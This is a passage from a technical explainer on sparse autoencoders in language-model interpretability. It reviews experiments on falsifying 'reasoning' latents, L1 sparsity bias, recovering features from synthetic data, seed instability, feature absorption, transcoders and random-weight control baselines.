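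Next, the team found the tokens and short phrases that most activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a short phrase with the words that usually precede it. They recalculated d between 500 texts with the insertions and 500 without, and kept the result from the most effective method. The table shows the range of results for each model.

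| Model | Candidates with any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Candidates with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

In the paper's headline result, 45% to 90% of candidates activate after the insertion. This range covers the 14 main configurations out of 22, on the first three models in the table, and includes small effects. If the values followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the insertion had a higher value than one without it 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Large effects are better evidence that a few words can activate a latent, but they are much less common, especially in the Gemma 2 models.

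In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' average peak value was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed nearly the whole gap between ordinary and reasoning text. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so in the typical case the inserted words closed only about a third of the gap. In this configuration, 45% of the candidates responded, the lowest share among the 14 main configurations.

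### Counterexamples for the remaining candidates

For the latents that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples, testing up to 20 latents in each configuration. Gemini was given a latent's top tokens and texts, proposed a pattern that the latent responded to, and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false alarm if the latent's activation rose above half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second kind paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the latent, and counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and had up to ten rounds to find three false alarms and three misses.

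A latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on a worked problem that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and then subtracted 4 stickers from 7. It was inactive on a paraphrase with the same subtraction but no first-person planning, but it was active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee, which included the words "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". Gemini's explanation after these tests was that the latent responds to first-person statements with such adverbs and words like "first" and "next". Another latent in the same model was active on advice to tourists about crossing a jungle to reach a temple, because the advice followed the pattern "To reach … first need to".

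The team examined 248 latents this way in the main experiments, and none met their definition of a reasoning latent. Gemini was highly confident in 236 of these verdicts. None of the 117 latents from the three additional models met the definition either.

The search needed only three successes in up to 50 attempts for each kind of error, so it doesn't give an error rate on ordinary text. But most latents failed quickly. Of the 153 in the paper's tally, three quarters needed no more than two rounds, which means at least three in ten attempts of each kind worked on them. The definition of reasoning is a more serious concern. One of the false alarms is a plan for packing china, with the plates wrapped separately and the cups cushioned first. Ma and colleagues class this as non-reasoning, but someone could reasonably call it step-by-step planning, in which case the latent needs a broader label,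 not one purely about wording. The paraphrases are harder to explain away, because they keep the calculation and the latent still stops activating.

### What a failed label leaves open

Ma and colleagues count a latent as a reasoning latent only if it is reliably active on reasoning, inactive on other text that contains phrases common in reasoning, and stable when a paraphrase changes the style but keeps the logic. All three conditions concern when the latent is active, so a latent could fail them and still affect what the model computes next.

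Suppose a latent is active only on the word "wait". A model often checks its work after writing "wait" in the middle of a solution, and later layers might use this latent to start the check. The label "reasoning" would be wrong, since the latent is also active on "wait for the bus", but the latent would still be part of how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues say that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, and that strengthening a latent for such a cue could change what the model writes. Their experiments refute the label but don't show that the model makes no use of the latent when it reasons. They also leave open whether a group of latents represents reasoning together, or whether one latent responds to both a phrase and some of the reasoning behind it. The paper's theoretical argument, that sparsity favours a stable cue over more varied content, is about what the SAE learns,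 so it doesn't settle these questions either.

The team ran a small intervention on Gemma 3 12B. For each of the three candidates with the highest d, they added the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at twice the latent's highest observed value. They then tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Latent | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
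|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the results as minimal changes or drops in accuracy. No latent improved either score, so there is no sign that strengthening one makes the model reason better. Adding the directions for the first two latents clearly affected the output, since GPQA accuracy fell sharply, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But this doesn't show that the model normally uses these latents. Adding a direction at twice the maximum takes the activations well outside their usual range, which could disrupt the model whatever the direction represents.

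## Theory and synthetic data: why training can produce meaningful latents the model does not use

Careless labelling could explain some of these failures, but the way SAEs are trained gives us reason to expect them even when labelling is careful. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents that fit their labels, yet still split the activations in a way that doesn't match what the model computes. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments on synthetic data, in which researchers build activations from known directions and check whether an SAE finds them.

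### Patterns that later layers ignore

Some interpretability researchers argued in early 2025 that decomposing the activations of one layer is likely to describe the activations rather than the model. Activations contain a huge number of statistical patterns from the text, and a model of finite size can't learn to use all of them. Since an SAE's loss has no term for what later layers do, nothing in its training separates the patterns those layers use from the rest.

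Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1, and later layers read only the second. A dictionary that captures only the first number explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance, but its reconstruction loses everything the model uses. It still scores far higher on explained variance than a dictionary that captures only the second number, which explains about 1% of the variance but keeps everything that affects the output.

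The researchers' own examples involve patterns that would also be easy to label. In one, a model receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but it computes with each number separately and never uses the relation between them. An SAE with enough latents can cover the curve in short segments, one per latent. Each latent then has a definite meaning, its segment of the curve, even though the model does not use the curve.

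Training can also favour latents for combinations of features that the model reads separately. Suppose a layer represents a coloured shape by adding a direction for its colour (blue or red) to a direction for its shape (square or circle), all of length one and at right angles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the latents "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" matches that computation, and it rebuilds a blue square exactly with two latents at a value of 1. A dictionary with a latent for each of the four combinations also rebuilds it exactly, with one latent at a value of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the separate latents and 1.41λ for the combined one, so training favours the combinations. A smaller λ narrows the gap but never reverses it. All eight latents would have excellent labels, but only the four for individual colours and shapes match what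 later layers read.

Dictionary size limits this effect. Representing 30 colours and 30 shapes takes 60 separate latents but 900 combined ones, so a small dictionary can't hold every combination. A larger dictionary has room for more of them, which may partly explain why latents become more specific as dictionaries grow.

A similar mismatch can arise inside an MLP. Suppose ten neurons approximate the square of a number x, and the next weight matrix sums their values to get the result. The result depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values, so changes along the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. But each neuron switches on at a different value of x, so an SAE may well learn latents for ranges of x, such as "x is between 3 and 4". In a case this small, we can tell from the weights which direction matters. This is much harder when 40,000 neurons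 compute 80,000 such functions at once, with ten neurons per function, because the directions that matter overlap with many by-products.

These examples prove that a mismatch is possible but not that it is common in language models. There is also some reason to expect agreement, because training strengthens what earlier layers write to the residual stream mainly when it helps later layers predict text. A direction with high variance is therefore more likely to be used than a random one. However, this argument doesn't apply to patterns that enter with the tokens themselves, or to by-products like the nine unused directions.

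### Why an L1 penalty keeps a cue and drops the rest

The penalty on latent values creates a further bias, toward whatever takes the same form every time. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, the January 2026 version of their study of reasoning latents, analyse this bias in a simple model. They treat an activation on reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

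h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how the solution breaks into steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, at right angles to each other and to the cue. Its average squared length is 1, so the varying part has an average energy (squared length) of b², however many directions it covers.

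The analysis gives the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for the cue and one for each of the other directions. With no penalty, it would reconstruct h exactly. Because the directions are at right angles, the loss splits into a separate problem for each one. If x is the activation's coordinate along a direction and z is the latent's value, the task is to minimise

(z − x)² + λ|z|

For positive x, the slope 2(z − x) + λ is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative coordinates work the same way, although a real SAE would need a second latent pointing in the opposite direction. The penalty therefore moves every coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and sets to zero any whose magnitude is smaller than that.

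Now set a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that the cue and the varying part start with equal energy and each coordinate loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 0.75², or 56%, of its energy. The varying part has the same total energy, but in small pieces. With 16 directions, the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√16 = 0.25, the same as the loss. With 100 directions it is 0.1, so only an unusually large coordinate survives. The ratio of the loss to the typical coordinate is

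u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

which is 1 for 16 directions and 2.5 for 100. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the varying part's energy that survives is at most 2φ(u)/u, where φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. For 16 directions this is 2 × 0.242 / 1, or 48%. For 100 directions it is 2 × 0.0175 / 2.5, or 1.4%.

The bound is loose. The same model gives an exact share of 2[(1 + u²)Q(u) − uφ(u)], where φ is the standard normal density and Q(u) is the area under it above u.

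| Directions in the varying part | Cue energy kept | Bound for the varying part | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 56% | 1.4% | 0.24% |

The sizes depend heavily on λ. If λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cue keeps 90% of its energy and the varying part keeps 42% even with 100 directions. A weaker penalty preserves more of the variation but leaves many more latents active.

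A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it has a similar bias. On average, K latents can capture at most K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the varying part's energy. For K = 5, this bound is 63% with 100 directions and 8.6% with 1,000. One latent is enough to represent the cue, and TopK keeps that latent whenever its value is larger than the K-th largest coordinate of the rest.

This could explain why a search for reasoning latents mostly turns up phrases. The analysis assumes a perfect dictionary and an activation that contains all the variation, yet the SAE keeps mostly the part that is easiest to label. The result depends strongly on assuming that the variation is spread evenly. If each style of reasoning had its own direction and only a few were present at a time, an SAE could represent them with a few active latents. The analysis also fixes the dictionary in advance instead of modeling how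 training produces it, and Ma and colleagues describe its value as "motivational". Since the calculation has no term for later layers, its result is the same whether the model later uses the cue, the variation or both.

### Recovering known directions from synthetic data

The correct feature directions in a real model are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore generated synthetic activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the ground-truth features, and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. In one version, every feature was active in 0.625% of activations. In the other, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in practice, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000.

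The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, each starting from the first latent, and every group must reconstruct the activation on its own. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data. The team counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

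| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reveal that TopK had found five or six times as many features as the others. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent. With equal frequencies, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, though BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Unless many latents were duplicates or inactive, most of the dictionary in these cases did not match any feature that had generated the data.

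The problem is hard because the features are crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.1. If 20 features are active with a strength of 1, the activation's projection onto an inactive feature's direction is noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will have projections above 1 by chance, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of an activation from directions that had no part in producing it.

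Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions. But this advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with parts fixed at random values remained competitive with fully trained ones. The team concluded that the synthetic result was an artefact of the simplified data.

The features in this test were also independent of each other, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together. The team argued that adding correlations would only make recovery harder, and repeated the test on data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that includes them. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies like animal, dog and golden retriever, in which the narrower feature can be active only if the broader one is. The table shows the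 results for 20 and 100 active latents. Similarity here is the average cosine between a true feature and the closest latent, so the figures are not comparable with the recovery rates above.

| SAE design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 / 0.947 | 0.644 / 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 / 0.889 | 0.441 / 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 / 0.891 | 0.322 / 0.489 |
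| Matryoshka | 0.773 / 0.840 | 0.309 / 0.375 |

TopK again did best, and high explained variance again accompanied poor recovery in the other designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got a more favourable result from the same benchmark. They trained narrower dictionaries of 4,096 latents and tested how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs, which did worst in the table, got their highest F1 score, about 0.88. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. The ranking of designs is unsettled because the two teams used different measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK.

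Their measure scores how well each latent tracks something real, whereas Korznikov and colleagues measure how many of the features the SAE found. A dictionary could do well on the first and badly on the second if its latents track common features accurately and miss most of the rest. Even so, the activations contain enough information to avoid many of the errors behind the SAE's F1 of 0.88, since linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974.

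Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that stronger correlations raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge features that often occur together into one latent. The conflict was sharper in matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left over. When the team packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

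The data in these experiments really are sums of sparsely active directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so the failures must come from the SAEs and how they are trained. The experiments test whether good reconstruction implies the right directions. They can't test whether a model uses the latents that people can interpret, because synthetic features have no text from which to label them and there are no later layers that use the activations.

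### Several dictionaries that all read well

If several dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, we can't tell from fit alone which one the model uses. This problem is called non-identifiability, and the coloured shapes are a small example of it. A practical way to check for it is to train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only its random initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs from different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity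 of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and the partner's vague label about characters inside longer words scored 0.56. Another latent's label, about definite articles and similar words in legal language, scored 0.91, although the latent had a cosine similarity of 0.27 with its partner. These examples were chosen for their high scores, and latents that appeared in more dictionaries were more readable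 on average. But whether training produces a particular readable latent can depend on the random seed.

Seed dependence shows that neither dictionary is a complete list of what the model uses. An unshared latent may still be real, because two incomplete dictionaries could each contain different parts of a longer list. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that the model uses a latent, because both SAEs learn from the same activations.

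To measure which latents recur across training runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that a latent with a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and had a match in at most 5% of them. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

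A latent may be unstable across seeds because it is noise, or because the SAE has found a real region of the activation space that it can divide up in many ways. To test the second possibility, the team built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane repeatedly, but a latent for one of the 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions in the plane reconstruct the data about equally well. The unstable latents in GPT-2 are somewhat similar. They span fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the region they span recurs across seeds. The team notes that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises this way.

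These results give some support to readable labels as evidence. Stable latents had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones. Removing stable latents also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio used because unstable latents are active less often. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. Among labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. A label that describes a phrase or a grammatical role is therefore better evidence of a reproducible latent than one that describes a fragment of a word.

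The design of the SAE matters too. At similar sparsity, the SAEs in the GPT-2 study gave these results:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty. TopK, which recovered the most features from synthetic data, was thus the least stable of the three on a real model. Choosing an SAE for its reconstruction quality can mean accepting more latents that depend on the seed. But the L1 bias toward combinations of colour and shape would recur with every seed, so stability doesn't prove that latents are correct.

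### How one latent absorbs another

A latent can also be stable and causally important while its label omits part of what it does. Absorption, which the sensitivity tests treated as a source of misses, has this effect. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the initial L and one for the animal. If each has its own active latent, the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" latent's decoder direction combines both, that latent alone can reconstruct the sum with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training then favours a dictionary in which the L latent is active on "lamp" and "letter" but inactive on "lion".

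Both labels are now incomplete, although each looks correct on the texts that activate its latent. The "starts with L" latent doesn't activate on "lion", and the "lion" latent also carries spelling information. Removing the L latent to erase first-letter information from the model would therefore leave that information in place for "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents such a case, in which a first-letter latent unexpectedly fails to activate and the absorbing latent carries the first-letter information to the output instead. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs in that study identified first letters as well as a linear classifier trained for the task.

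Measuring absorption requires knowing the correct label for each input in advance, which is why first letters are a convenient test. In the procedure *Tree SAE* (2026) summarises, researchers first train a linear classifier to find the direction in the activations that represents a letter. They then pick the latents that best predict the letter and count the words on which those latents fail. Abstract concepts such as deception have no comparable set of correct labels, so absorption would be harder to notice there.

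### Training on what the model does next

One response to all this is to change the loss so that it depends on the model's computation as well as its activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) takes this approach. During training, the reconstruction replaces the original activation, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the loss compares the resulting predictions with the original ones:

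loss = KL(p, p̂) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here p and p̂ are the model's probabilities for the next token with the original activation and with the reconstruction, and KL is a standard measure of how much they differ. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the example with two numbers, training on this loss would preserve the small number that later layers use and could discard the other 99% of the variance without increasing the loss. A latent that has no effect on the output only adds to the penalty, so training tends to switch it off.

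However, the loss does little to constrain how the prediction is computed. A reconstruction could produce the right output through a different computation in the later layers, so its latents could affect the output without matching the original computation. A variant of the method addresses this by also requiring the activations in later layers to stay close to their original values. The paper reports that training was robust across two random seeds in layers 2, 6 and 10. But two seeds are a small test, and SAEs with an L1 penalty are fairly stable anyway, so the robustness can't be credited to the end-to-end loss alone.

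Transcoders tie the dictionary to one step of computation instead of the whole remainder of the model. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a few active latents from a wide layer. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss, which in the notation used here is

loss = ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

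An ordinary SAE has x where this formula has MLP(x). With MLP(x), representing an input pattern that the MLP ignores does not lower the loss, so training does not push the dictionary to include it.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace how latents affect each other. The direct contribution of one latent to the raw score of another in a later layer is

contribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where fᵢ is the earlier latent's value, dᵢ its decoder direction and eⱼ the later latent's encoder direction. If the value is 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Only fᵢ depends on the text. The other factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input, so researchers can study a connection without relying on a particular set of examples.

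In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small handles "greater than" comparisons. They found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, in how faithfully they preserved the model's behavior, and in human interpretability. This suggests that tying latents to computation need not make them less readable, at least at these sizes. It is weaker evidence that the latents are the units the MLP works with, because a transcoder can match the MLP's output by a different method. Later layers might also ignore part of that output, which the transcoder is still trained to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues haven't run their random baselines on transcoders and don't claim that their results apply to them.

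The coloured shapes remain a problem for both methods. If later layers read colour and shape separately, a single latent for "blue square" leads to exactly the right output and has a smaller penalty than two separate latents. An end-to-end SAE would therefore favour the combinations, just as an ordinary one does. So would a transcoder, if the MLP's output were the sum of two orthogonal parts, one that depends on colour and one that depends on shape.

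One proposal is to train dictionaries for several layers together and penalise the connections between them. Suppose the next layer has four latents, for blue, red, square and circle. If the current layer has the same four latents, each needs one connection, for a total of four. Combined latents such as "blue square" each need two connections, one to a colour and one to a shape, for a total of eight. A strong enough penalty would favour the separate latents. But the researchers who made the argument about activations doubted in early 2025 that any public method, in its basic form, could handle all of their examples.

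## Control experiments with random weights

Text alone may supply enough structure to make latents readable, so researchers need to know how readable latents are when the model has learned nothing. They can measure this with a null model, one that lacks the learned structure in question. If a score is as high on the null model as on the real one, it can't be evidence of that structure.

### A test from image classification

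The idea comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

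The gradient map of the simple model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A method whose map stays the same when the weights change can't be describing what the model learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of why a network recognised a bird, so people who judged the maps by eye could easily miss the failure.

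The result of such a test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for trained models and looked different for a random one. A failed control therefore shows that a score is uninformative on the data tested, but a harder task might still separate the trained model from the random one.

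### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same logic to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

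| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | As trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same noise, but with the trained embeddings |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values, before any training |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token occurs |

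In the three random networks, a word such as "tasks" has the same input vector every time it occurs, even if that vector is arbitrary. In the noise control, the word's vector changes with every occurrence, so the activations contain no consistent information about which word it was.

The TopK SAEs had 64 latents per model dimension, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. The team picked 100 random latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labeled them, then acted as the judge in fuzzing, the task of telling correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The team scored the judge by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

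On the largest model, the results for the three random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, while the noise control was close to 0.5. The paper also includes scores for individual latents. The sixteen from the trained model range from 0.63 to 0.99 and average 0.85, and five from the noise control range from 0.46 to 0.57 and average 0.51. If scores elsewhere vary as much as those sixteen do, an average over 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.01. The test could therefore miss a gap of 0.03 between the trained and random networks, but not a gap as large as the one between the trained network and the noise control.

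Explained variance followed the same pattern, with the random networks generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control. The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did, perhaps because they keep the trained matrices' overall scale.

The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that auto-interpretability scores rise with model size because each latent in a larger dictionary covers less and is easier to describe. At 64 latents per dimension, the dictionary grows from about 33,000 latents for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest. But when the team cut the 1-billion-parameter model's dictionary to two latents per dimension, with four active, reconstruction became much worse while auto-interpretability scores hardly changed. Dictionary size may therefore not be the main reason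 scores rise.

### How random layers preserve the structure of text

Text is sparse before any network processes it, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show how this structure could survive random layers. Suppose an activation x combines a few active quantities z along the directions in a matrix D, plus some noise e. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

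x = Dz + e

Wx = (WD)z + We

The same few quantities are active as before, and only their directions have changed, from D to WD. Unless W makes those directions too similar, an SAE can search for the new directions just as it searched for the old ones.

Real layers are also nonlinear, so the team passed synthetic data through a small random network with a ReLU. The data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. At the same explained variance, an SAE could encode the original data far more sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference was much smaller after the random network. The team concluded that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever its input. When they repeated the test with GloVe vectors, which are an older way of representing words as lists of numbers, both the word vectors and matching noise became easier to encode after the random network.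 Random layers could thus preserve sparse structure, add to it, or both, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

The latents suggest that preservation matters a good deal. In layer 24 of a re-randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent activates on "tasks" in all its top examples. In layer 20 of another, a latent activates on "Stark", whether it comes from Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, or the film character Tony Stark. Its automatic label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, although the latent simply detects a string of letters.

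### A measure that separated trained from random

The SAEs on trained and random networks had similar scores but different kinds of latents. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues looked at how each latent's activity is spread over tokens. If pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activity in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a latent active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is divided equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2. The paper's reported values all lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to have been rescaled.

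Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained network but stayed low in the random networks. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the six printed latents from layers 0 to 8 have an average entropy of 0.09, and the ten from layers 12 to 28 average 0.47. But entropy can't identify learned latents by itself, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer, and its five printed latents average 0.57. The control's latents were active on many tokens, with no pattern that a label could describe.

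In the random networks, labels generally did worse as a latent's activity spread over more tokens. The trained model was distinguished by latents that were active on many different tokens (high entropy) and still fitted their labels (a high score). One in layer 16 responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as street numbers and postcodes, and has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96.

This makes a label that covers many different tokens better evidence of learning than one that names a single word. It is less safe to infer that a latent with a single-word label reflects no learning. A latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of zero, although it depends on context that a single-token detector would ignore. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy isn't a direct measure of how abstract a latent is. They argue that high average scores don't establish that SAEs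 on trained models find anything beyond what random models contain, but they don't claim that these SAEs find nothing more.

### Trained and random networks that did differ

Two earlier comparisons had more favourable results. Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores separated their trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the trend with model size in the Pythia models, though their transformer is far smaller than the models people now study with SAEs.

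The other comparison, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used SAEs trained on transformers that had learned to predict moves from transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but the position of every piece follows from them, so the researchers could check latents against properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties of this kind, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece.

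Their coverage score takes the F1 of the latent that best detects each property and averages it over all properties. A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well latents that were at least 95% precise in 1,000 games predict the positions in another 1,000. According to Heap and colleagues' summary, SAEs extracted meaningful structure from the chess games considerably better when the transformer was trained than when its weights were random.

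Heap and colleagues' explanation is that concepts in language tend to be rare and to match the sparse structure of text, which may not be true of chess. A knight fork, for example, may be important without being rare. The chess test also gives much less credit for copying the input than the language test does. A network can pass on the word "tasks" without computing anything about it, but to represent a knight on f3 ten moves after it arrived, the network has to keep track of the board. However, the chess test depends on the researchers' choice of properties, and Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their latents reflected surface features of the transcripts, which the scores do not count.

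### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In another kind of control, the model stays trained and part of the SAE is random. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests separated good reconstruction from recovery of the true directions, trained three baselines of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- The Frozen Decoder has random decoder directions that never change, while its encoder learns freely.
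- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so training can change only each latent's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random decoder directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. For the label scores, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents per SAE and judged 50 activating and 50 random texts for each latent. The probing test picks the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone predicts the concept, with guessing scoring 0.50.

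The editing test is RAVEL. Researchers run a sentence such as "Paris is in France" through the model and encode the activation for "Paris" with the SAE. They then copy some latent values from "Tokyo", using a trained mask that selects which latents to copy, and put the decoded result back into the model. The edit works if the model now places Paris in Japan but still describes its people as French speakers. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact (cause) and one for preserving the other facts (isolation). With cause at 80% and isolation at 66%, the score is 0.73.

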